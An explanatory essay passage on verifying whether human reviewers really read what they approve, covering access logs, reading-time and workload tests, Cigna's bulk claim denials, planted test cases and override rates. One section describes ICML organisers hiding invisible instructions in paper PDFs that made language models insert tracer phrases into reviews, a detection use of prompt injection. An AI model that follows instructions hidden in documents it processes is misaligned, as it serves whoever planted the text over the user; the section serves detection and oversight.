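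The sensor still can't show that she looked at the patient, and its signal may pass through a closed door. A 2023 incident in Los Angeles suggests that even close contact can prove little. Attackers beat a man in the showers of a county jail and dragged him to a bunk, where staff did not discover him for nearly four hours. During that time, staff cleared his wristband in a headcount, although he was bloody, bruised and swelling. The department reprimanded one officer.

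Comparing paper records with proximity sensor records could hide an improvement in how often nurses check patients. Suppose nurses made 70% of the required checks but initialled all of them on paper. If they made 90% after the hospital introduced sensors, and the sensors recorded this accurately, the recorded rate would fall from 100% to 90% even though patients were getting more visits. To see the improvement, the hospital would need an independent measure from before and after the change, such as corridor video of a random sample of checks. It would also need video from ordinary shifts, when no evaluator was on the ward.

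## Access logs and reading time

A nurse who reviews a test result on a computer leaves a more detailed record than one who looks in on a patient. The software can log when the result reached her, when she opened it and when she closed it. Many hospitals, banks and insurers already collect these entries, so checking them costs little. But the entries only show the computer's activity, so someone still has to infer what the nurse did.

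### What each entry leaves open

Suppose a hospital's software sends a doctor an abnormal X-ray report. The server writes a "delivered" entry when it places the report in her inbox, and an "opened" entry when her computer requests the full text. The viewing program may also record how far down she scrolls. If she has to press a button to acknowledge the report, pressing it creates another entry. The last entry is written when she closes the report or the program logs her out.

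| Event | What the entry supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The report reached an inbox | Whether the doctor is at work and still responsible for the patient |
| Opened | Someone using her login displayed the report | Whether it was her, and whether she looked at it |
| Scrolled | The end of the report appeared on the screen | Whether she read anything on the way down |
| Acknowledged | Someone pressed the button | Whether she read the report before pressing it |
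| Closed | The report left the screen | Whether she had finished or the program timed out |

Access logs can both overstate and understate what someone has read. Some programs display the next message automatically when the user deletes the previous one, so the log may show that a doctor clearing her inbox opened reports she never looked at. It may also list a report as unopened when she read a colleague's printout or saw the whole report in the preview. Email read receipts have the same problems, because the recipient's mail program may refuse to send one, or may trigger one by downloading a hidden tracking image before she has seen the message.

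Log entries can be more informative together than separately. If the log shows that a doctor acknowledged a report but has no earlier "opened" entry, she probably pressed the button without reading the report, unless the alert contained the full text. If both entries exist, she may have read it, but FINRA's rule on business messages rightly does not count opening a message as reviewing it.

### Abnormal scans at a veterans' hospital

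*Timely follow-up of abnormal diagnostic imaging test results in an outpatient setting* (Singh and colleagues, 2009) tested whether opening an alert predicts that anyone acts on it. The researchers tracked electronic alerts about seriously abnormal scans at a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital between November 2007 and June 2008. They called an alert "acknowledged" if a clinician opened it within two weeks, and they counted every opened alert as read. They then searched medical records and contacted clinicians to find out whether anyone had followed up within four weeks, for example by ordering another test.

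The hospital performed 123,638 imaging studies in that period, of which 1,196 generated alerts. Clinicians left 217 of the alerts (18.1%) unopened, and 92 alerts (7.7%) had no timely follow-up. Timely follow-up was missing for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

These percentages imply that clinicians had opened about 71 of the 92 alerts that nobody followed up. A manager who used the log to find neglected patients would have investigated 217 unopened alerts and found only about 21 of the 92 neglected cases.

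Clinicians also followed up on roughly 196 alerts that they had not opened in time. They could have learned of these results in other ways, such as from the full report in the patient's record or a phone call from the radiologist. A follow-up test is therefore weak evidence that someone read the alert.

Opening alerts may still improve follow-up. The study included only 217 unopened alerts, so its data are compatible with a follow-up rate up to about seven percentage points higher for opened alerts. Some clinicians may also have left an alert unopened because they already knew the result and had acted on it, which would make unopened alerts look less dangerous than they are.

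How the hospital delivered the alert seems to have mattered more. When an alert went to two clinicians instead of one, the odds that it went unopened were about twice as high, and so were the odds that nobody followed up. Each clinician may have assumed that the other would deal with it. When the radiologist also spoke to someone about the result, the odds of a missed follow-up were 88% lower. But radiologists may have been more likely to call about the most alarming scans, which might have received attention anyway.

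The 92 missed alerts included 26 new diagnoses, 11 of them cancer, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows*. After the researchers called the physicians about these alerts, half of the cases received follow-up within a week.

Later research suggests the problem extends beyond one hospital. *Adherence to National Guidelines for Timeliness of Test Results Communication to Patients* (Meyer, Scott and Singh, 2022) cites estimates that up to 62% of abnormal laboratory results and 36% of abnormal radiology results lack timely follow-up. These are upper estimates, so a typical clinic may do much better.

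Since 2015 the VA has required clinicians to tell patients about abnormal results within seven days if the results need action, and within fourteen days if they do not. An auditor can therefore check whether the clinician told the patient, which happens after she opens the alert and which the patient can confirm. Telling the patient still does not show that the clinician understood the result, since she could send a standard letter without thinking about it.

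Another approach is to search for abnormal results that were not followed up. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* used programs called electronic triggers to search VA records from 2006 to 2019 for possible delays after six kinds of abnormal test result. For example, a trigger might search for patients with blood in their stool and no later colonoscopy. This would catch a neglected result whether or not a clinician had opened it. It would also flag some patients who had declined the procedure or had it at another hospital, so a person would have to check the flagged cases.

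### Comparing hospital logs with direct observation

American hospitals keep detailed access logs mainly because privacy law requires them to. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* traces the requirement to the 2005 security rule under the US health privacy act. A log designed for privacy has to reliably record who looked at whose record and when, but it doesn't have to measure attention. Researchers who use these logs to study how clinicians work therefore have to check them against what clinicians actually do. The best check is a time-and-motion study, in which an observer follows clinicians and records when each activity starts and ends.

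*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* made this comparison for 101 patient visits at Sutter Health, a hospital group in California. The log contained every time the researchers needed. Observation was the best available check, but the observers recorded when staff logged in and out for only about three-quarters of the visits.

The log was accurate on average because early and late errors largely cancelled out, but it was less reliable for individual visits. For physicians' log-ins, the standard deviation of the difference between the two methods was more than seven times the average difference. A manager could use such data to estimate how long a clinic's doctors usually spend at the computer, but it is weaker evidence that one doctor rushed one patient. The comparison covered the timing of events such as logging in and did not test whether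 anyone had read what was on the screen.

Published studies often do not explain how they measured reading or working time. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review, found 58 articles that measured "active" use of a medical record system. Only 34 explained what counted as active or cited an article that did. Software from Epic, one of the largest suppliers, uses a five-second threshold to identify inactivity. A doctor who studies a difficult result for a minute without touching the mouse may therefore seem to have stopped working. A test based on active time could penalise the most careful readers, particularly if the results they read fit on one screen.

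### The reading-time test

An auditor can compare how long an item was open with the minimum time a competent reader would need to read it. If the item was open for less than that, the reviewer did not read it in full.

An organisation could ask several experienced reviewers to read a four-page incident report as fast as they can while still being able to answer questions about it. If the fastest takes 90 seconds, a colleague who had the report open for 12 seconds did not read all of it. Having it open for longer would not prove that she had read it, as the Canaccord case showed.

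A very short reading time is weak evidence that a reviewer didn't read an item unless the log covers every time she could have read it. She might have read it carefully on Monday and reopened it for five seconds on Tuesday to sign it. The auditor should therefore add up all her visits before the signature and find out whether she had a paper copy. He should also measure the full time from opening to closing the item, because a count of active seconds might exclude time she spent reading.

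Access logs can overstate total reading time when a reviewer has several reports open at once. If she opens 30 reports at 9:00 and closes them all at 9:10, the log shows ten minutes for each, or five hours in total. She actually had ten minutes, an average of 20 seconds per report. The auditor can find the true total by counting each minute once, however many reports were open during it.

The minimum reading time should also reflect how much of the item the reviewer needs to read. A doctor may need only the conclusion of a radiology report, and an experienced reviewer can skip standard wording that she has seen hundreds of times. Either could review the item properly without reading all of it. An auditor who wants to avoid false accusations should choose a low minimum, although more careless reviews will then pass.

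Reviewers who learn the minimum reading time can wait until it has passed. This may be visible in the data, because a person who is reading usually takes longer over longer or more unusual items. If a reviewer spends between 91 and 95 seconds on every report, whether it has one page or ten, she is probably waiting for the time to pass. Such a pattern is a good reason to ask her about a few reports, but it doesn't prove that she skipped any particular one.

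### The workload test

Some organisations keep no log of individual items or will not share one. An outsider can still compare the number of items with the time staff had. Two reviewers working six hours each have 43,200 seconds between them. If their employer claims that they reviewed 10,000 alerts in a day, they had an average of 4.3 seconds per alert, even if they took no breaks and did nothing else.

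If S is the number of seconds available, N the number of items and m the least time a proper review takes, the largest share they could have reviewed is:

S ÷ (N × m)

If a proper review takes at least 30 seconds, the two reviewers, working six hours each, could have properly reviewed at most 1,440 of the 10,000 alerts, or 14%. At least 8,560 alerts did not get a proper review, even if the reviewers signed off on them. An employer can do the same calculation before promising a regulator that people will review every alert. Reviewing all 10,000 at 30 seconds each would take 14 people working six hours each.

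The test does not show which alerts the reviewers neglected. They might have spent 40 seconds on each of the 1,000 most serious ones and dismissed the other 9,000 in less than an hour. That could be a sensible use of their time, but the employer would be wrong to claim that they had reviewed all 10,000.

Grouped alerts complicate the calculation. If one broken sensor produced 9,000 identical alerts, a reviewer could examine the sensor once and close them all properly. She would have to check that they had the same cause, since an emergency might be among them. N should therefore be the number of separate judgements the job requires, and an employer that reports an N smaller than the number of alerts should be able to explain how it grouped them.

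Passing the workload test is weak evidence of review. If the two reviewers had received only 500 alerts, they would have had 86 seconds for each, but they might have spent the day on something else. The test is most useful when the claimed number of reviews is far too high for the time available, because it then needs only a staff roster and a count, neither of which depends on what the reviewers wrote about their own work.

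### Cigna's denials in bulk

The best-known dispute over reading time concerns the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system that compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. Cigna pays the claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor it employs, who signs the denials.

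ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 claims took about ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

The article attributes the average to internal documents but does not give the calculation. The doctors signed claims in batches, so the figure is presumably the total time divided by the number of claims. If the total covered only the time between opening and signing each batch, it would leave out any time a doctor had spent studying the coverage policy beforehand. It also would not show whether she looked at some claims in a batch longer than others.

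Such averages are easy to invert by mistake. A counter on Rucker and colleagues' web page estimated how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied while a visitor was reading. One saved copy shows 6,618 claims after 1 hour, 31 minutes and 55 seconds, which is 1.2 claims per second. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the number should have been about 4,600.

The workload test is useful here because it does not depend on the disputed average. An internal scorecard listed about 121,000 PxDx claims for one medical director, Cheryl Dopke, in January and February 2022. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the scorecard's figures were denials. If Dopke had spent eight hours on these claims on each of the roughly 40 working days in those months, she would have had about 9.5 seconds per claim. That is eight times the reported average, but still too short to open and read a patient's file.

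Cigna disputes the reported average, but much of its defence concerns what the doctors had to read. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as code-matching software that used neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In a public fact sheet, Cigna said the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94% of claims. It compared PxDx with the code checks used by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. ProPublica noted that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but, unlike PxDx, does not refuse payment on medical grounds.

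In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, Cigna says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also says that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate and would not support the plaintiffs' claims anyway. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

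If a proper review has to include the patient's medical records, both the reported average and the workload calculation are strong evidence that doctors did not do one. If it requires only checking two codes against a familiar policy, 9.5 seconds might be enough, although 1.2 seconds still seems too short for all the information Cigna lists. A doctor could move faster if every claim in a batch had the same mismatch, because one decision would cover them all, but she would then be reviewing Cigna's rule rather than the individual claims.

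Dopke signed Cigna's denial of Nick van Terheyden's claim for a $350 vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient. An outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Spending more time comparing codes could not have shown Dopke that the test was justified.

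Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue but dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna had submitted evidence that PxDx had not denied their claims. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes his view that when a health plan requires a medical director to decide what is medically necessary, Cigna cannot let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

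Under this reasoning, the doctor's click is an acknowledgement and cannot replace her judgement. As Courthouse News points out, a judge at this stage considers only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim, so this is not a finding that Cigna's doctors failed to use their judgement. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

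No court had ruled on the reading times by late August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses. The two sides asked the court to let the plaintiffs request class-action status on 29 October 2026. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit under way in Connecticut shares much of the same evidence. If Cigna logged when each doctor opened and signed each batch, those entries could replace the disputed average.

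### Eye tracking, cameras and written reasons

Access logs record what was on the screen, so an employer that wants stronger evidence has to observe the reviewer or ask her to produce something. An eye tracker estimates where she is looking, usually from infrared light reflected by her eyes. Unlike an access log, it can show that she never looked at the line containing a warning. A gap in the recording does not prove that she looked away, because glasses, poor calibration or a change of posture can also cause gaps.

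People can look at something without noticing it. In an experiment published in 2013 by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into one of the scans, and 20 of the radiologists did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. Radiologists would probably be better at noticing a disease they were looking for than a gorilla they did not expect, but the experiment shows why eye tracking cannot prove that a reviewer understood what she looked at.

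An eye-tracking record is harder to fake than an access log. A reviewer can leave a file open while she does something else, but to fake an eye-tracking record she has to move her eyes over the text for about as long as reading would take, which saves her little time over reading it. However, she may still be thinking about something else while her eyes move over the text.

Eye tracking has considerable drawbacks. Gaze recordings can reveal tiredness and perhaps signs of illness, and an employer could use them to rank or dismiss staff. Reviewers might also change how they work to look thorough. An expert often goes straight to the two places that matter, but if her employer rewards looking at the whole screen, she has a reason to spread her attention evenly. Eye tracking therefore seems less suited to everyday supervision than to a short trial with volunteers, which can show whether people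 overlook part of a display.

A camera pointed at the reviewer is cheaper but less precise. It can show that she left her chair, fell asleep or spent the afternoon on her phone, but not whether she read a particular alert, because she can face the screen while watching something else on it. As in the Los Angeles jails, filming may change little unless somebody reviews the footage, and the employer then has to verify that review too.

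Software can sound an alarm when the reviewer looks away for too long. This may be worthwhile where a few seconds matter, such as when someone is supervising a moving vehicle. In an office, it would often interrupt people who had turned away to think or consult a colleague. Constant filming can also damage trust. Staff who believe their employer expects them to cheat may be less willing to admit they missed something, and the employer would lose one of its best sources of information about failed reviews.

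Written reasons are less intrusive than monitoring the reviewer's body because they concern only the work. They are good evidence of review if they include a detail that the reviewer could have got only from the item. An auditor can check such a detail in a few seconds.

Reviewers who must write a note on each item can paste in the same sentence every time, which is easy to detect. They can also ask a chatbot to summarise the item, which is harder to detect, and the note then shows only that the chatbot processed the file. Software can also write reasons for a decision that nobody has considered. Cigna says that its denial letters gave specific reasons and named the relevant coverage policy, but a program could fill in both from the codes on the claim.

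A short question about the item is harder to prepare for. After a nurse closes a chart, the software could ask her for the highest temperature on it and compare her answer with the data. She could still look up that number without considering what it meant, so some questions should ask what she would do about it. A colleague would have to judge those answers.

Asking reviewers about every item would usually take too long. At 20 seconds each, questions about 10,000 alerts would take more than 55 hours, while the two reviewers have 12 hours between them. Questions about a random 2% of the alerts would take 67 minutes, or about 9% of their time. If the reviewers could not predict which alerts they would be asked about, they would have a reason to read every alert, provided their employer gave them enough time.

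## Planting test cases with known answers

An employer can test whether a reviewer notices faults by mixing planted cases, which are test items with known answers, in with the real items. The catch rate is the share of planted cases that she flags. Real faults would also test this, but they may be months apart, and the employer may never learn which ones she missed. Asking her about a random alert can show whether she took in a detail, but not whether she would notice a fault.

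### Building, hiding and withdrawing a case

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its analysts review the payments its software sends them. A fraud specialist invents a customer, an account history and a payment with a fault that a competent analyst should notice, such as an invoice from a company that closed last year. The fault should be about as hard to spot as real fraud and visible only to an analyst who opens the file. The specialist also invents some harmless payments, because an analyst who flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

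The bank adds these cases to the normal queue at random. They should look like the other cases, so an invented customer whose account number starts with 999 would spoil the test. Neither the analyst nor her supervisor, who might warn her, should know which cases the bank has planted, so somebody outside the team has to keep a list of them.

The software records whether she flagged each case and the reason she gave. The reason matters because she may have flagged the payment for something trivial and never noticed the closed company. After she decides, the bank tells her that the case was a test and shows her any fault she missed. Telling her immediately helps her learn, but waiting until the end of the week makes it harder for colleagues to warn each other.

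The bank's software also has to withdraw each planted case after she decides and before anyone acts on it. Otherwise the bank might send money if she approved the payment, or report an invented customer to the police if she flagged it. In January 2010, Slovak police testing airport security hid explosives in an unsuspecting passenger's luggage and failed to remove them, and he flew to Dublin with them.

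### Fictional threats in airport luggage

Airport screeners check X-ray images of luggage for guns, knives and bombs. For at least two decades, airports have planted test cases using threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of such an item to the image of a passenger's real bag. Many countries require it. Airports usually do this to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues.

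A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, he has to examine the bag again without the added image, because the bag might also contain a real weapon. If it was not, staff search the bag. If he doesn't react to a fictional threat in time, a message tells him that he missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

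Buser and colleagues analysed four years of results from one European airport, where 728 screeners had seen nearly 1.2 million fictional threats. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose catch rate on the fictional threats was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

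Catch rates for fictional threats were higher than the success rate in covert tests, so an airport should not expect a screener who catches 90% of fictional threats to find 90% of real ones. The results are more useful for comparing screeners with each other or tracking one team over time. For example, CASRA (2023), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners' catch rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then fell faster.

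Comparing individuals takes a lot of planted cases, because a screener who happens to get easy images will look better than he is. Psychologists measure this problem with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability R, a test k times as long has reliability

kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. The usual advice is to have a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, and by the formula that takes about 1.7 times as many cases.

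The airport needed 159 cases per screener to reach 0.8 in the first half-year and 324 in the last. By then, 82% of the screeners had seen too few. This matters because EU rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate is too low, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their catch rate.

The number rose because the average catch rate had climbed towards 90%, so the measurable differences between screeners were smaller. The screeners may have become better at the job, or they may have started to remember the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% a year. The average screener saw 345 fictional threats every six months, so over four years he would have seen many of the images more than once.

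Some fictional threats also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from their own airport and judged 34% to be unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse.

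Such flaws appeared in 65% of the images of loose items in trays, compared with 8% of the images of bags. The screeners had spent an hour learning about possible flaws before they rated the images, so they may have noticed more than they would at work. When the researchers just asked whether the threat looked artificial, the figure was 14%. Even so, screeners at this airport caught 88% of fictional threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think they would probably catch fewer real ones.

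Airports can avoid many of these flaws by preparing images of whole bags in advance and discarding the bad ones. This works for checked luggage because the screener usually does not see the bag itself. At a passenger checkpoint, the screener would notice that the image did not match the bag.

### From the catch rate to the share of items read

A catch rate is not the share of items that someone read. A reviewer can read a case and miss the fault, or flag a case without reading it. Let r be the share of items she reads, d the chance that she detects a fault when she reads, and g the chance that she flags an item she hasn't read. Her catch rate c is then

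c = rd + (1 − r)g

which can be rearranged to give

r = (c − g) ÷ (d − g)

Suppose the bank plants 60 faulty payments and an analyst catches 42 of them, so c is 0.7. If she detects 90% of the faults in payments she reads and never flags a payment without reading it, the bank can estimate r, the share of payments she read, as 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78.

She may instead have skimmed all of them. If skimming gave her a 70% chance of noticing each fault, her catch rate would be the same. The estimate is therefore best understood as the share she would have had to read carefully, leaving the rest unopened, to get the same results.

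To measure d, the bank can give the analyst a set of cases in a quiet room and have someone make sure she reads every one. The bank should draw these cases and those in her queue from the same pool, splitting it at random so that neither set is harder. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating such tests periodically and having reviewers do them without AI assistance, since their unaided skill may decline.

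People usually try harder when someone is watching, and they find faults more easily when faults are common, so the supervised test may overestimate d and therefore underestimate r. The radiologists in the mammography study caught 70% of cancers at work and 88% in the laboratory. With g at zero, the formula would imply that they left a fifth of the images unread at work, but a more likely explanation is that cancer was rarer there than in the laboratory. An employer should not accuse anyone of skipping work because of a modest gap between c and d.

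The distinction between r and d still matters. An analyst with a catch rate of 45% might read half of her cases and detect 90% of the faults in them, or she might read 90% of her cases and detect half of the faults in those. In the first situation she needs more time or closer supervision, and in the second she needs training or an easier task.

The harmless planted cases allow the bank to account for careless flagging. Let f be the share of them that she flags at work, and h the share that she flags when she reads under supervision. If she cannot tell faulty cases from harmless ones without reading them, g affects both kinds equally and cancels out:

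r = (c − f) ÷ (d − h)

If the analyst flags 10% of harmless cases at work and 5% under supervision, some of her catches were probably luck, and r is 0.6 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.71 instead of 0.78.

Hofer and Schwaninger describe airports using harmless virtual bags in this way for hold luggage. Measuring false alarms is harder at passenger checkpoints, because the system records an alarm whenever a screener flags a bag with no fictional threat in it, even if the screener has found a real knife. In Hofer and Schwaninger's data, the share of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners, so a high catch rate may partly reflect a habit of flagging more bags.

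### How many cases to plant

A reviewer who catches all of her planted cases may have been lucky. If her true catch rate were 95%, she would have a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of catching 59 cases in a row, and a lower catch rate would make that chance smaller. Catching all 59 therefore supports a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Using 58 cases would be just too few for that confidence level, because the chance of catching them all would be 5.1%.

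The table gives the number of cases for other catch rates, also with 95% confidence.

| Catch rate to support | Cases needed if she misses none | Cases needed if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The bank should choose the number of test cases before it starts, because if it kept adding cases until the result looked good enough, the stated confidence would be too high. It also shouldn't require a perfect score on 59 cases to pass, because even a reviewer who catches 98% of cases would miss at least one about 70% of the time.

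For the analyst who caught 42 of 60, a standard method (the Wilson interval) gives a range of plausible catch rates. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.7 and n = 60, this gives about 57% to 80%. Dividing both limits by 0.9 gives a range for r of about 64% to 89%. The bank can be fairly confident that she isn't reading everything carefully, but it can't tell whether she neglects a tenth of her work or a third.

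This range also assumes that d is exactly 90%, but the bank had to estimate d too. If she caught 54 of 60 cases under supervision, d could plausibly be from 80% to 95%. Allowing for both uncertainties widens the range for r to roughly 63% to 93%.

Collecting 59 cases can take a long time. If 2% of the items in a queue are planted faults, a reviewer has to get through 2,950 items to see 59 of them, which would take nearly twelve working weeks at 50 items a day. A team of ten could do it in about six days, but the result would apply to the team as a whole and could hide one person who reads nothing.

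It is much quicker to detect that an analyst has stopped reading the outputs altogether. An analyst who reads everything and detects 90% of faults would miss three planted cases in a row only once in a thousand times. Three misses in a row are a good reason to ask her what happened, although in a large team tested all year, somebody will eventually miss three in a row by bad luck.

### Gold-standard questions in data labelling

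Companies that train AI systems pay people to label data, for example by marking whether a photograph contains a pedestrian. The companies often mix in items, known as gold-standard questions, that experts have already labelled. If a labeller gets too many of these wrong, the company may discard the rest of his labels or stop giving him work.

Guessing matters more here than in fraud review, because every item needs an answer. A labeller who clicks "yes" or "no" at random will get half of the questions right, so g is 0.5. If a labeller gets 80% right and careful labellers get 95%, r is 0.3 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.67. That labeller could have ignored a third of the photographs.

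He could do even better by always choosing the more common answer. If 90% of the gold-standard photographs had no pedestrian, he could score 90% by clicking "no" every time. The company can prevent this by including a pedestrian in half of the gold-standard photographs, or by scoring the two kinds separately.

The expert's answer can also be wrong or debatable, especially when the task is to judge whether a comment is offensive. If several otherwise reliable labellers give the same "wrong" answer, the company should check the question before penalising them. The company also needs a large, changing stock of questions, because labellers who see the same ones repeatedly can memorise them and share the answers.

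### Reviewers who hand their work to an AI

A labeller can also pass the test by giving every item to a chatbot, and a bank analyst might do the same by pasting in each payment and copying the chatbot's verdict. If the chatbot is good at spotting fraud, she will have a high catch rate without reading any of the payments. The formula then estimates how much of the work she or the chatbot read.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which relies on researchers to review submitted papers, checked whether reviewers were violating its policies on large language models (LLMs). *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) is the organisers' own account. One policy banned reviewers from using LLMs, and the other let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish their reviews. Everyone assigned to the ban had either chosen it or said that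 they would accept either policy.

The organisers planted instructions to language models in the papers instead of errors. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. Text in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, told any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer, the phrases would probably appear in the review. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a human was very unlikely to write both by accident.

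The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked each one, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these people, who were reviewing on behalf of their own submissions. They also removed from the pool 51 reviewers, a group that overlaps with the 506, who had used a language model in more than half of their reviews.

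Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, so a match is strong evidence that the reviewer used a language model. But he may still have read the paper carefully before asking a chatbot to write the review. The organisers say they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

The absence of the phrases is much weaker evidence. In the organisers' experiments, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could delete the phrases or rewrite the text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. The 1% figure is therefore probably too low, and its denominator includes reviewers the ban did not cover. Hidden instructions may stop working as AI companies train their models to ignore them.

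In 2026, ICLR, another machine-learning conference, instead required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what the model wrote. An employer could adopt the same rule but would still need to check whether its staff followed it. It could plant cases that a chatbot is likely to get wrong and a careful person would get right, such as a payment whose fault depends on something the analysts discussed that morning. Such cases are hard to invent, and one that works against one chatbot may fail against the next.

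### Objections and replies

Reviewers may recognise the planted cases. Suppose a third of them look fake, and an analyst flags all of those but reads only half of everything else. If she detects 90% of the faults in what she reads, her catch rate will be 63%, and with g at zero the formula will give an r of 0.70 instead of 0.5. The bank can reduce this risk by altering real past cases instead of inventing new ones, and by asking analysts afterwards to guess which cases were planted. Harmless planted cases also help if they have the same signs of being fake, because an analyst who flags whatever looks fake will flag them too.

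Even a realistic planted case may be easier to catch than the errors that matter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on faults that an AI system produced by her miss rate on faults that someone planted independently. The paper uses this ratio to test whether the reviewer shares the system's blind spots. A ratio well above 1 would also be a sign that an employer's planted cases were too easy. To calculate the ratio, the employer needs a set of real faults that it has found in some other way.

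Planted cases also make faults more common, so reviewers may catch a larger share of them than they would without the test. The catch rate is a fair measure of how staff work while the employer keeps planting cases, but it becomes misleading if the employer tests people for a month, stops, and continues to quote the result.

The improvement may not extend to kinds of fault the employer never plants. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two target letters. When the extra displays contained only one of the letters, students became no better at finding the other.

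Reviewing the planted cases usually takes little time. At a planting rate of 2%, an analyst who reviews 100 payments a day gets two more, which add six minutes to her day if each takes three minutes. Building convincing cases takes much longer. A bank can save time by giving the same case to several analysts, but one of them may then tell the others about it.

A planted case can also set off a real response before anyone withdraws it. An analyst might call the police instead of pressing the button, or a nurse might leave a sick patient to attend to an invented emergency. Where people have to act within seconds, it is safer to run the test as a drill, with extra staff to cover the real work.

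Frequent tests can also make staff less likely to believe that a threat is real. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine shows that it contains no fictional threat. They recommend adding frequent covert tests with real items, which also cover manual searches and pat-downs.

Some staff may see planted cases as entrapment. In law, entrapment usually means inducing someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. A planted fraudulent payment doesn't induce an analyst to skip her work, since she only has to review it like any other payment. But she would have a fair complaint if her employer tested her in secret, used a case nobody could have solved, or disciplined her after one miss.

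The employer can address most of this complaint by announcing that it plants cases without revealing which ones they are. The airport's screeners knew about the fictional threats, and the ICML reviewers had explicitly agreed to the ban. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* page warns that organisers may reject the papers of people who break the rules and share their names with other conferences. Staff should be able to see the cases they missed and challenge the expected answers. They have less reason to hunt for planted cases instead of real ones if the employer uses the results mainly to adjust workloads and training.

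## Override rates, second reviews and spot checks

Convincing planted cases take a lot of work to build, but most automated systems also make real mistakes that an organisation can use to test reviewers. The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, is very easy to calculate but hard to interpret unless the organisation knows how often the system is wrong.

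### What an override rate can show

Suppose a city uses software to decide 2,000 applications for housing benefit, and an officer has to confirm or override each decision. To find the software's error rate, the city picks some applications at random and has experienced staff decide them without seeing the software's answer or the officer's. They conclude that the software gets 4% wrong, so the 2,000 decisions should contain about 80 errors. If an officer who reads attentively finds half of the errors, she should override about 40 decisions, but this officer has overridden two.

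If N outputs have an error rate of e, and she detects a share d of the errors in the outputs she reads, the share she has read is roughly

r = overrides ÷ (N × e × d)

which gives 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. She may have been unlucky, but there are limits to how unlucky. If she had read 16% of the decisions, she would have made about six overrides on average, and the chance of making two or fewer would have been only about 5%. The city can therefore be 95% confident that she read no more than about 16%.

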